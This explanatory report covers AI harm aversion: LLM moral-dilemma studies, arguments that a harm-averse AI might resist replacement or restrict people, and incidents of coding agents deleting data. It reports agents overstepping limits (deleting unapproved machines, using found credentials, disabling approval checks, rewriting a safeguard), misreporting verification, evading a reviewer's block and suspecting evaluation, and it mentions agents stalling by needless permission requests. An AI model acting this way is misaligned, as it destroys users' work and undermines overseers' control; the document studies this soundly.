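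Changing the instructions had large effects. When the eight models reasoned step by step before answering, their average rate of omission bias fell from 30.0% to 14.0%, while action bias rose from 6.2% to 14.3%. Stating a general moral principle first also helped on average. But omission bias rose to 40.4% when the models had to give a tentative answer and then argue against it, and to 56.7% when they had to imagine the opposite version of the dilemma. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that commits to inaction early may use its later reasoning to justify that choice.

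The scoring also cannot distinguish omission bias from a mere preference for the word "no", because "no" always means inaction. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated several such effects by asking ten models about 20 dilemmas in many equivalent forms, 1.35 million times in all. The forms varied in whether the question asked about approving or opposing an act, which answer came first, and whether the answers were words or neutral labels such as A and B.

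On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of −0.70 towards the word "no" and a separate bias of −0.21 towards whichever answer came last. When the answers had neutral labels, it showed no clear preference for rejecting a proposal. Some of its apparent omission bias may therefore come from how the answers were worded. GPT-5.6-Luna, by contrast, showed almost no bias towards either word but a preference of 0.42 for the affirmative verdict. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) likewise found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's choice.

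Huang also found that it works better to let models state their decisions in their own words. Of 23,035 such responses, 97.5% committed to one course of action, and the two other models that classified them never assigned the same response to opposite courses. The decisions also agreed well with numerical ratings that the models had given separately. Researchers could use this method to measure omission bias with pairs of dilemmas like the one about the deer, without asking a model to choose between the words "yes" and "no".

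Even a perfect measure of inaction would not measure aversion to causing harm. In some of the paired dilemmas, the decision-maker has already scheduled the act, such as a bank transfer, and must decide whether to cancel it. Suppose a coding agent has scheduled a deletion and then learns that there is no backup. An agent that favours inaction lets the deletion go ahead, while one that is averse to causing harm cancels it, because otherwise it would cause the loss. A model that advises inaction may still act rashly when it has tools, as the shopping agents that paid without asking did.

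### What people expect of a robot

A designer might try to settle the question by asking people what they want machines to do. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) gave 1,002 US adults a version of the trolley problem. Four miners are trapped on a runaway train that is about to hit a wall. Someone at the scene can divert it onto a side rail, where it will kill one other miner.

Each participant read one of four versions. In the first, a human repairman was at the switch, and in the second, an advanced repair robot was. The third used the same robot but stated that the company's engineers had programmed it. The fourth also had the robot at the switch, but participants judged the engineers and what they should program it to do.

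| Who is judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot that engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People therefore judged the robot much like the repairman until the description mentioned its programmers. When it did, the share who thought the robot should divert the train fell by 10.4 percentage points. The share for the engineers was 13.4 points lower than for the robot alone. Both differences were statistically significant, but neither share differed significantly from the repairman's. The evidence that people hold programmers to a stricter standard than a person at the scene is thus weaker than the evidence that mentioning programmers changes how people judge a robot.

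Chen and Xie offer two possible reasons. Programming a robot to sacrifice one person makes the sacrifice a standing policy, which may seem worse than a single decision made under pressure. People may also object to letting a machine make such a decision at all. Of the participants who judged the programmed robot, 12.4% wrote that their objection was mainly or partly that robots lack moral agency. The distinction between killing and letting die appeared in 14.2% of written explanations about the repairman and 12.0% about the engineers, but in only 7.2% about the robot in either version. A language model sorted the explanations, and the researchers treat this analysis as exploratory.

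A majority in every group still wanted the train diverted. An agent that strictly refused to cause a death would act against the wishes of about two-thirds of these participants, and people might not excuse its refusal. Chen and Xie cite thirteen studies by Malle and colleagues in which people held humans and robots to similar standards but blamed humans less than robots for choosing inaction.

Of the 1,002 participants, 89 said that diverting the train was impermissible but should happen anyway. They may have thought that saving four lives was worth doing but did not make the killing innocent. A rule that only permits or forbids an act can't express that view, but a designer could program a robot to divert the train and require an investigation afterwards.

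The study has clear limits as a guide to design. It used one dilemma, in which everyone knows for certain who will die, and it didn't specify whether the engineers had written explicit rules or trained the robot on data. Much of the case for making machines reluctant to cause harm depends on uncertainty about outcomes, which the dilemma leaves out.

### Why a machine might need the asymmetry

If an agent causes harm whenever it expects a greater benefit, its safety depends on how accurate its expectations are. Suppose an agent considers 10,000 times whether killing one person would save five, and this is true only once. The agent recognises the true case, but wrongly reaches the same conclusion in 1% of the others. If it acts on its judgement, it kills about 101 people and saves five, whereas five people die if it always refuses.

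In this example, acting on the judgement saves lives on balance only if the agent makes fewer than four mistakes for each true case, which requires an error rate below about 0.04%. The argument for refusing is therefore strongest where justified harm is rare and mistakes are hard to rule out. It weakens as the agent's judgement improves, or where justified harm is common, as in medicine, where surgeons routinely harm patients to cure them.

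Manipulation makes the problem worse, because someone who wants the agent to do harm can invent an emergency. A finite weight on harm gives little protection, since the manipulator can easily invent a bigger one. If the agent won't kill one person to save five, the manipulator can claim that a million lives are at stake. A prohibition, which works like an infinitely strong prior, removes the reason to invent emergencies. The manipulator can still get the agent to do nothing by telling it that a useful act would hurt someone. But other people can often step in when an agent fails to act, whereas they can't reverse a death it has caused.

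D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, gives related reasons to put an AI system's safety ahead of its moral judgement. Trusting that judgement requires trusting that the system's moral rules are correct, that training instilled them, that the system applies them correctly, and that it uses accurate shortcuts when it can't apply the rules directly. If each of these claims has an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 66%. Safety measures are also usually reversible, so people can relax a restriction that proves unnecessary, but they usually can't undo the worst harms.

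The asymmetry also makes an agent easier to predict. If a rule forbids deleting a database, a user only needs to know the rule and whether the agent follows it to predict whether the agent will delete one. To predict an agent that weighs every consequence, the user has to know what it believes about the future and how much it values each outcome. Predictability matters more for software than for a person at a railway switch, because thousands of copies of an agent may act on the same mistaken belief at once.

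These arguments support a rule against causing harm for a supposed greater good, but not a general preference for inaction. If a chatbot advises a patient to go ahead with surgery that is already scheduled, but advises against scheduling the same surgery when it isn't, its preference for inaction doesn't protect anyone from a mistaken belief.

### The paralysis argument

One objection is that the asymmetry, taken seriously, forbids almost everything. D’Alessandro summarises an argument to this effect that Mogensen and MacAskill published in 2021. It runs roughly as follows:

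1. The reasons against causing a harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing an equal one.
2. The reasons against harming are also much stronger than the reasons for providing an equal benefit, so a harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are far greater than its harms.
3. Many everyday acts slightly change when children are conceived, and therefore which people are born.
4. Whoever helps cause a person to exist also helps cause everything that person suffers and does to others, and the same goes for that person's descendants.
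5. Everyday acts therefore cause vast harms and vast benefits over time, and the benefits are unlikely to be far greater than the harms.
6. Such acts are therefore wrong. Someone who does nothing only allows the harms that happen anyway, which is much less serious.
7. People should therefore do as little as possible.

Mogensen and MacAskill want people who accept the asymmetries either to change their views or to agree that they should work to improve the far future. They don't present their argument as a reason to do nothing.

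The same problem can arise without any births. Suppose ten people in a city will have serious accidents next year. A delivery robot holds up traffic for a few seconds, so ten different people have the accidents instead. The total is unchanged, but the trip has harmed ten people who would have been safe. If each accident counts as one point, an agent that subtracts counterfactual harm from its score with an aversion of λ = 1 loses 10 points for the trip. Unless the delivery is worth more than that, the robot scores higher by staying in its garage. This is the inaction trap again, and a better model of the world makes it worse because the agent can trace more harms back to its own movements.

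D'Alessandro endorses a reply by Unruh, who holds that the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against allowing it only when the behavior raises someone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand. The robot's setting off doesn't make anyone in the city more likely to have an accident, so the ten harms and the ten escapes cancel out. Driving fast past a parked truck is different because it raises the risk for anyone who may be about to step out from behind it.

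This reply suggests that a designer should penalise raising a particular person's or group's risk, rather than every harm traceable to the agent. The designer still needs a limit, because every real car trip slightly raises the risk to people along the route. The risk also depends on what the agent knows. If it has no information about who is behind the truck, it needs a sensible estimate of the chance that someone is there, or it will wrongly conclude that it is endangering nobody.

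### Could an agent that hates causing harm be dangerous?

D'Alessandro argues that a powerful AI system with a strong aversion to causing harm might threaten humanity. The argument concerns deontology, the family of moral theories based on rules and duties. Moderate versions allow serious harm only for a far greater benefit. For example, they forbid killing one person to save another, but may permit it to save a million.

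The danger begins with a conclusion about having children, which builds on the work of the philosopher David Benatar:

1. Having a child causes someone to exist who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a kind of harm, and causing pleasure is a kind of benefit.
3. A harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are far greater than its harms.
4. For the child, the expected benefits of being born are not far greater than the harms.
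5. Having children is therefore wrong.

Benatar thinks most lives are very bad. If the asymmetry between harm and benefit is strong enough, the argument works without that claim, because even a fairly good life may contain too much pain to satisfy step 3.

An AI system that accepted this conclusion might simply refuse to help anyone have children. Most deontologists think that a duty not to kill governs one's own acts and doesn't permit killing one person to stop someone else from killing five. But D'Alessandro describes two ways the system could still become dangerous.

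A machine might try to prevent its own future wrongs. Suppose it expects people to use it to settle other galaxies or create vast numbers of digital minds. If it aims to commit as few wrongs as possible over its lifetime, disabling about 10 billion people now could seem better than helping to create 10²³ later. Or it might want other people to avoid the wrong too. It could then attack no one and instead try to persuade political leaders that humanity should stop having children, and it might be very persuasive.

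One reply is that a system with these views would switch itself off rather than harm anyone. D'Alessandro answers that developers would replace a system that kept refusing requests or shutting down, and might build a successor that couldn't shut down and would have to choose its next-best option. The first system might also regard that successor as its future self, or as something it was responsible for, and so have a reason to prevent the replacement.

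A designer could also weaken the asymmetry, so that a harm counts only twice as much as an equal benefit. Having a child would then be acceptable if the expected benefits were at least double the harms. But a weaker asymmetry makes the system more likely to harm some people to help others, and gives less protection against mistakes and manipulation.

Unruh's reply to the paralysis argument may not help here, because it relies on comparing a person's risk with what that risk would otherwise have been. Someone who would otherwise never have existed has no such alternative risk to compare.

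The argument is most worrying for a very powerful system that bases all its conduct on one moral theory. When a theory leads people to a monstrous conclusion, they usually take that as a sign that the theory is wrong, and D'Alessandro doubts that we can rely on AI systems to do the same. The argument matters much less for a coding agent that has been trained to be averse to deleting data and has no position on whether people should have children. D'Alessandro also accepts that deontological rules may be useful in some settings, and that some may produce safe behavior.

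Other theories of duty have different problems. Some philosophers deny that harms to separate people add up, and one of their proposals is to choose whether to save a small group or a large one by a lottery weighted by group size. If an AI system had to choose between human extinction and the loss of half the population, such a lottery would give extinction a one-in-three chance.

### Writing the rule

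The obvious safeguard is to add a strict rule, such as "never kill people", on top of whatever else guides the agent. Almost every act carries some risk, so the rule has to allow small risks. D'Alessandro points out that the rule then can't be used to choose between options that are all too risky. An agent that had to choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction would have no reason to prefer the thousand deaths.

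A designer can fill this gap by adding a second instruction to choose the option with the least expected harm when every option breaks the rule. The permitted level of risk remains somewhat arbitrary, like a speed limit. These forced choices should also be rarer for a software agent, which can usually stop and ask, than for a moving car.

The wording of the rule matters too. D'Alessandro notes that a duty to ensure that you don't kill innocent people is ambiguous, because "ensure" might include preventing your own future killings by any means. Suppose a disk is nearly full, and tonight a clean-up script will destroy the only copies of five customers' archives. An agent can prevent this only by deleting a sixth customer's archive now. The table shows what the agent would do under four versions of a rule, depending on who wrote the script. In the last column, where another team wrote it, the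 agent can also lock that team out of the disk before the script runs.

| Rule | The agent wrote the script | Another team wrote the script | It can lock the other team out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never delete an archive | Deletes nothing | Deletes nothing | No reason to |
| Delete as few archives as possible over time | Deletes one | Deletes nothing | No reason to |
| Let as few archives as possible be lost, whoever deletes them | Deletes one | Deletes one | Locks them out |
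| Never delete an archive, and otherwise prevent as many losses as possible | Deletes nothing | Deletes nothing | Locks them out |

The rule in the top row gives the strictest asymmetry, but under it five customers lose their data instead of one. The next row shows how an agent could do harm now to avoid doing more later, which is the reasoning that worries D'Alessandro. A designer could produce this agent by accident. If training subtracts a point for every archive the agent deletes and adds up the points over the whole task, the agent loses 1 point for deleting one archive now and 5 for letting its own script run. A penalty in the reward therefore teaches the agent to minimize the total harm it does itself. To get the behavior in the top row, the designer needs a check that blocks each forbidden command as it comes up, like the ban that stopped agents in text games from choosing immoral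 actions.

In the bottom row, the agent deletes nothing but has a reason to take control away from other people. Locking a team out of a disk may be harmless, but the same reasoning could lead a more powerful agent to restrict people for their own good.

The agent could instead have a narrower duty to warn the people responsible whenever it saw that data was about to be lost, without having to prevent the loss itself. It would still never delete an archive without permission. In the example, it would warn the customers' account manager and the author of the script, and ask which archives to keep. If nobody answered before the script ran, five archives would be lost, and the designer would have to defend that result to the customers.

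## Coding agents that delete data in use

People now let coding agents work on real files, servers and databases, where a wrong command can destroy someone's work. OpenAI has described how it trains its models to avoid this and has published test scores for a series of them, so readers can compare the scores with what the agents later did in use.

### Rewarding an agent for leaving edits alone

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), a report on the model's capabilities and safety, warns that a simple instruction such as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to run commands that permanently delete files. OpenAI had also noticed that its Codex models, which write and run code, were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered changes the user had made during a task. For example, if a user corrects a line in a file the agent is editing, the agent might find that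 the file no longer matches what it wrote and restore its own version, erasing the correction.

To train against this, OpenAI had another model play the user and make conflicting edits during the agent's practice tasks. The agent earned a reward if it finished without reverting those edits. This rewards restraint, whereas the RLVP method described earlier mainly penalises the destructive command.

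OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describe the same training. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI also added instructions to its command-line program so that the model would clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

The table lists the scores from these cards and two later ones, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A higher score means the model more often avoided destroying the user's changes.

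| Model | Release of its card | Destructive actions avoided |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | Earlier model, for comparison | 66% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | Earlier model, for comparison | 70% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 75% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | 76% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 90%, later 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 83% |
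| GPT-5.6 Terra (smaller) | July 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (smallest) | July 2026 | 73% |

The training with a simulated user may account for less of this rise than it seems. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the first model whose card describes that training, scored only five points above its predecessor. The largest jump came with GPT-5.3-Codex, when OpenAI added written instructions to be careful. OpenAI tested and released several of these models with such instructions, then stopped relying on them for GPT-5.6, and the score fell. The scores therefore may not reflect the models' disposition alone, though we can't tell from them how much the instructions contributed, because the models also differ in other ways.

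*ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the improvement but points out that 88% avoidance still means data loss in the other 12% of cases. OpenAI deliberately put the conflicting changes in its test, so an ordinary user would lose data far less often. But the test covers only one way of losing data.

### A second test, and a very different result

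OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reports another test, in which the agent has to undo its own changes after a long session where the user has also been working. The agent has to work out which changes are its own, and it can't pass by refusing to revert anything.

| Model | Reverted perfectly | Preserved the user's work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 9% | 18% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 18% | 53% |
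| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 57% |

GPT-5.3-Codex avoided destructive actions in 88% of cases on the original test but preserved the user's work in only 8% on this one. It also did worse than GPT-5.2-Codex, which it had beaten by 12 points on the original test. The sessions in this test are long and deliberately difficult, which explains some of the gap. Still, a model that had learned to protect other people's work in general should have improved at least somewhat over GPT-5.2-Codex on both tests.

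Training with a simulated user had taught the models to leave an edit alone when it appeared mid-task, but that gives little guidance when the task itself is to delete things. OpenAI then trained its agents on this situation too, rewarding them for reverting their own changes while protecting simulated user work. GPT-5.5 did much better, but still failed to preserve the user's work in 43% of cases.

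OpenAI also replayed parts of real coding sessions from its staff and had GPT-5.5 take the next turn, while a second model simulated the outside tools. A monitoring model then looked for misbehavior. Compared with GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, and took action when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of this was minor, but an agent that mistakes someone else's work for its own could delete it even while trying to follow a rule against deleting other people's work.

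### GPT-5.6 Sol goes further than users asked

OpenAI wanted GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, to work more independently without becoming less cautious. But Sol, the largest model in the family, avoided overwriting the user's data in 83% of test cases, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5.

The same card also reports a stricter measure, which counts an attempt as a success only if the agent completes the task correctly and overwrites nothing. This measure doesn't reward inaction, since an agent that did nothing would score 100% on avoidance but zero here. Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 44%, so the more independent model overwrote more data without completing more tasks safely. It may have asked users fewer questions, which neither measure counts.

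In replayed coding sessions, OpenAI found that Sol took serious unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real use inside the company showed a similar increase. OpenAI defines these as actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval or disabling a monitoring system. It says the absolute rate remained low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later replay of 54,218 tasks that produced 73 flags of this severity or worse for Sol, or about one in every 740 tasks. At that rate, a company that ran 10,000 such tasks a day could expect 13 or 14 flags, though only some would involve lost data.

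In one case from the July card, a user had approved the deletion of three remote virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a server. Sol couldn't find machines with those names where it looked, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them, and forcibly removed working copies of code. Sol later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might be lost, and it stopped when the user objected.

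The user had authorised a deletion, so Sol would have seemed to satisfy a rule against deleting without permission, but it didn't have permission to delete these particular machines. The mismatched names and the activity on the machines were both warnings that something was wrong. The monitor's summary doesn't show whether Sol thought these were the intended machines under new names or just similar ones it could clear.

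OpenAI attributes such behavior to eagerness to finish and a loose reading of instructions, where the agent treats anything the user hasn't clearly forbidden as allowed. It suspects that part of the increase comes from Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, which OpenAI staff often use. Instructions that stressed persistence could make the problem worse.

Two other cases fit this account, although neither involves deletion. In one, a job couldn't read its files, so Sol searched hidden stores of login credentials and copied some to another machine, though the user had only asked it to keep the job running. In the other, Sol edited a research draft to say that it had verified an equation when it hadn't.

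OpenAI first advised people to supervise the agent, especially during long tasks, and said that reducing this behaviour was a major research focus for later models. For GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, OpenAI reports addressing the behaviour throughout training, from choosing the text the model first learns from to grading its actions in reinforcement learning. The training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions across many kinds of task, instead of relying on one kind of conflict with a simulated user.

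### Losses with other developers' models

Models from companies other than OpenAI have also destroyed data. In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its production database, the live copy that its customers relied on. According to an account published by its founder, Jer Crane, the agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in a coding tool called Cursor. It was working in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It chose to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

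The volume held the live database, and the deletion also removed the backups stored with it. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't checked. Railway later recovered the data, but the agent could not have predicted this.

In an earlier case, from July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead, so each file the agent moved replaced the one before it, even though the agent was not trying to delete anything.

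The table sets out what each agent apparently took itself to be doing.

| Case | What the agent apparently assumed | What was true | Sign that it missed or ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, virtual machines | The user's approval covered these machines | The user had named others | Different names, programs still running |
| Claude Opus 4.6, PocketOS | The volume belonged only to the test setup | It held the live database | It had not checked what the volume contained |
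| Gemini CLI, moved files | The new folder existed | The agent had failed to create it | The folder was missing |

The middle column is partly guesswork, because a model's later explanation of its mistake can be plausible without matching what led to its actions. The commands it ran are firmer evidence. In the Gemini case, the sequence of moves makes sense only if the folder exists, so a mistaken assumption that it did explains the sequence well. At PocketOS, the agent's search for a token shows that it was also working hard to get past an obstacle.

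### No aversion, a weak one, or a mistake

An agent might delete someone's data because it has no aversion to doing so, because its drive to finish the task outweighs its aversion, or because it wrongly assumes the deletion is harmless. Each explanation implies something different about when deletions occur and what would reduce them.

| Explanation | When deletions should occur | What should reduce them |
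|---|---|---|
| No aversion | Whenever deleting is convenient, even if the agent isn't stuck | Training that makes deletion costly |
| An aversion outweighed by the drive to finish | Mostly when the agent is stuck, and more often if told to persist | A larger penalty, or less reward for finishing at any cost |
| A mistaken belief that the act is harmless | When it is unclear what the data are or whose they are | Checking the target before acting |

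The records fit least well with the explanation that Sol had no aversion at all. An agent without any caution should have done worse than Sol, which left the user's data intact in 83% of cases in a test designed to provoke overwriting, and stopped clearing the virtual machines once the user objected. Neither fact proves that Sol had an aversion, since it may have left the data alone because it had no reason to touch them, and stopped because it was following instructions.

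The evidence for a drive to finish is stronger, at least for Sol. OpenAI observed more serious misbehavior alongside greater persistence, and it tested Sol's response to obstacles directly. In simulated office work, Sol met a barrier such as a message denying it access, and at the highest reasoning setting it tried to get around the barrier in 64% of attempts. Most of these situations had low stakes, however, and an agent that is reckless about access rules could still be careful about deleting data.

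Mistaken belief best explains the Gemini case and at least part of what happened at PocketOS. It also fits GPT-5.5's tendency to treat existing work as its own, but it can't explain every case. When OpenAI tested whether a monitor could detect destructive behavior from Sol's written reasoning, it found that Sol described its planned deletions and changes to existing work more explicitly than GPT-5.5 did. In those cases the agent had recognized that the work existed, but it may have judged the work disposable or thought the task required removing it.

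These explanations can combine, because an agent that is keen to finish has less reason to question a convenient assumption. Suppose an agent is 98% sure that a volume holds only test data. Checking would take five minutes, and deleting the live database would lose 500 hours of work. The expected loss from deleting without checking is 0.02 × 500 = 10 hours, which is 120 times as long as the check takes. The agent would need to be more than 99.98% sure for skipping the check to make sense.

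An agent wouldn't need any special aversion to causing harm to conclude that it should check before deleting data. An agent that skips the check is either far too confident or gives the loss very little weight. Being suitably averse to destroying data includes checking before acting, so an agent's mistaken belief that a deletion was safe doesn't show that it had this aversion.

Researchers could separate the explanations by giving an agent four versions of the same cleanup task. In two versions the agent can finish without deleting anything, and in the other two it gets stuck. Each pair includes one version that clearly labels the data as another person's and one that leaves the ownership unclear. If the agent deletes clearly labelled data only when it is stuck, its drive to finish is outweighing its aversion. If it deletes only unlabelled data, the main problem is what it assumes about ownership.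 If it deletes labelled data even when it isn't stuck, it has little or no aversion.

### Why one trigger doesn't cover the others

The three losses began with a missing name, a login problem and a failed command. OpenAI had used a different situation in training, in which the user's edit conflicts with the agent's own. An agent that had learned only to respect conflicting edits would have found none of the three situations familiar.

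The training may have taught the coding agents to be cautious in response to features of the practice tasks rather than to the possibility of permanent loss. The same may be true of the office agents that went on to buy things in an online shop without asking.

The results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that broader training carries over better. After Astra finished training, OpenAI built a new test around a safety feature of Codex in which a second model reviews certain commands and can block them. The test starts just after the reviewer has refused a command. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of attempts at the highest reasoning setting, mostly by trying something similar, while Astra never did. In the test with access barriers, also built after training, Astra tried to get around the barrier in 19% of attempts, compared with Sol's 64%.

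The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra simulated hacking exercises with internet access switched on. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was allowed, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. This resembles Sol's tendency to treat anything not forbidden as permitted, although these attacks aren't deletions. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so the institute couldn't tell how far the result would apply to real systems.

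### Permissions, backups and questions

People often respond to such incidents by arguing that an agent's disposition matters less than the system around it, and PocketOS is a strong example. A token limited to its intended task would have stopped the agent, and a confirmation requirement might have. A backup stored elsewhere would have made the data recoverable. These safeguards protect against careless agents, malicious agents and tired employees, and they don't require finding out what a model assumes.

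OpenAI uses several such protections. By default, Codex agents run in a sandbox, an isolated environment without network access where they can change files only in the current project. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* adds that, in practice, the danger comes from a few commands. If so, a program could block those commands until a person approves them.

Asking the user for confirmation also works well in OpenAI's tests of simulated office work. The tasks deliberately include unclear instructions and easily confused items, but each has a safe solution. OpenAI ran them with and without giving the agent a written policy on when to stop and get the user's approval. The table shows how often the agents produced unwanted outcomes.

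| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy eliminated Sol's destructive actions in these tests and cut its unwanted outcomes by more than half. The rate of destructive actions for the two smaller GPT-5.6 models also fell from 2.4% to zero. A designer who cared only about deletions could conclude the policy was enough.

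In the other rows, however, Astra without the policy produced fewer unwanted outcomes than Sol with it, so better training helped more than the written policy. Unlike a locked permission, the policy is an instruction to the model, so it works only if the agent recognises that a situation calls for approval and is disposed to ask for it.

Stricter protections also have gaps. A sandbox confines an agent to the project folder, but the user's unsaved edits are in that folder, so the sandbox can't prevent the losses that OpenAI's original test measures. A filter for a few dangerous commands would have missed the Gemini agent's file moves, and it would have caught the PocketOS deletion only if it also covered requests to the hosting company. People also loosen restrictions to get more done. OpenAI let users turn on internet access because they had asked for it, and users can also approve commands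 that run outside the sandbox.

A capable agent may also remove the protections itself. In one of OpenAI's replayed sessions, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to find and fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected systems and turned off the requirement to approve each action. In another session, Astra rewrote a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code to go live, adding an exception. Astra received fewer serious flags than Sol overall (34 compared with 73), but it was flagged more often for searching for credentials. The agent at PocketOS got past its permissions the same way.

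Permissions and backups are therefore the better defence against an agent's honest mistakes, and they should come first because they work whatever the cause. The agent's disposition matters most where it can change its own limits, where the user has granted broad access, or where no backup exists. It also affects how much people have to restrict the agent to use it safely.

### What extra caution costs

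Every question an agent asks takes up the user's time, and a user who gets too many may start approving them without reading them. OpenAI treats needless asking as a fault. One scenario in its July card concerns an agent that avoids work by requesting permission when the task is clear and no policy requires approval. OpenAI also stopped relying on cautious instructions for GPT-5.6 partly because it wanted agents to be more independent.

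The published results offer little evidence that Astra's lower rates come from asking or refusing too much. OpenAI says that Astra refuses harmless requests less often than its predecessors, but it measured this on requests about sensitive topics, not on file operations. The office tests count unwanted outcomes and not completed tasks, so an agent that did nothing would score perfectly. A better check would be the stricter measure from the GPT-5.6 card, which requires the agent to finish the task without overwriting anything, especially if combined with a count of the agent's questions.

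Asking the user for permission doesn't guarantee safety either. In the hacking exercises, Astra often asked but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, it had noted in its reasoning that the messages were automated.

Low rates in tests may also understate the problem if a model recognises that it is being tested. In the replayed coding sessions, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected an evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out every session in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, which suggests that its suspicions don't explain the improvement. Suspicions that the model doesn't write down could still affect the results. *GPT-6 Astra*, another commentary on LessWrong, accepts that the model is better at avoiding destructive actions but objects to drawing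 broad conclusions about a model's alignment from tests of everyday tasks. It adds that Sol had been much worse at avoiding such actions than Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, one of which deleted the PocketOS database.

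## Driverless cars near people on public roads

Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several US cities. Their record shows how cautious these cars are around people, and how that caution leads to sudden stops and blocked streets. It can't show which training method produced the caution, because the cars combine learned models with parts that engineers design by hand. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, describes fast and slow AI components that predict what other road users will do. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, also designs its cars to follow the speed limit, which a rule can achieve without any aversion to harm. A low injury rate could come from any of these parts, or from sensors that cover every direction at once.

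### Injuries to pedestrians and cyclists

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they were in, whoever was at fault, with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance. The last column of the table is based on a 95% confidence interval for Waymo's counts, with the human figures taken as exact.

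| Crashes that injured someone | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Range that chance allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |
| All types | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The figures for human drivers start from police reports of crashes on surface streets in the same areas. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, then raises the count to include the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. That correction is a national estimate and may not be accurate for these cities, but without it the reduction would still be about 89% for pedestrians and 80% for cyclists.

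Waymo's crashes are compared with an average for all drivers, including people who are drunk, texting or speeding. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo can't calculate a separate crash rate for them. If sober, attentive drivers injured pedestrians half as often as the average driver, the comparison figure would be about 46 crashes, and Waymo's 7 would still be 85% fewer. The method also doesn't adjust for the time of day. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

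Waymo did this study and has an obvious interest in the result. However, it has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals, it takes the data on its own crashes from reports it must file with the US road-safety regulator, and anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. The reductions have also held up as the cars have driven more miles. Over the first 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists.

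The figures are weaker evidence about deaths, the clearest case of irreversible harm. Waymo groups fatal crashes with those that cause serious injuries. Its cars were in about 3 of these crashes, and human drivers would have been in about 58. Waymo says its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

### The child outside the school

Injury counts can't show whether a car was driving cautiously before a person appeared or only reacted quickly afterwards. A crash near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 illustrates the difference. The main facts come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

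At about 8:30 in the morning, a Waymo dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left and drove on at 17 mph with nobody inside. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo braked, hit her and stopped almost immediately. She had minor injuries.

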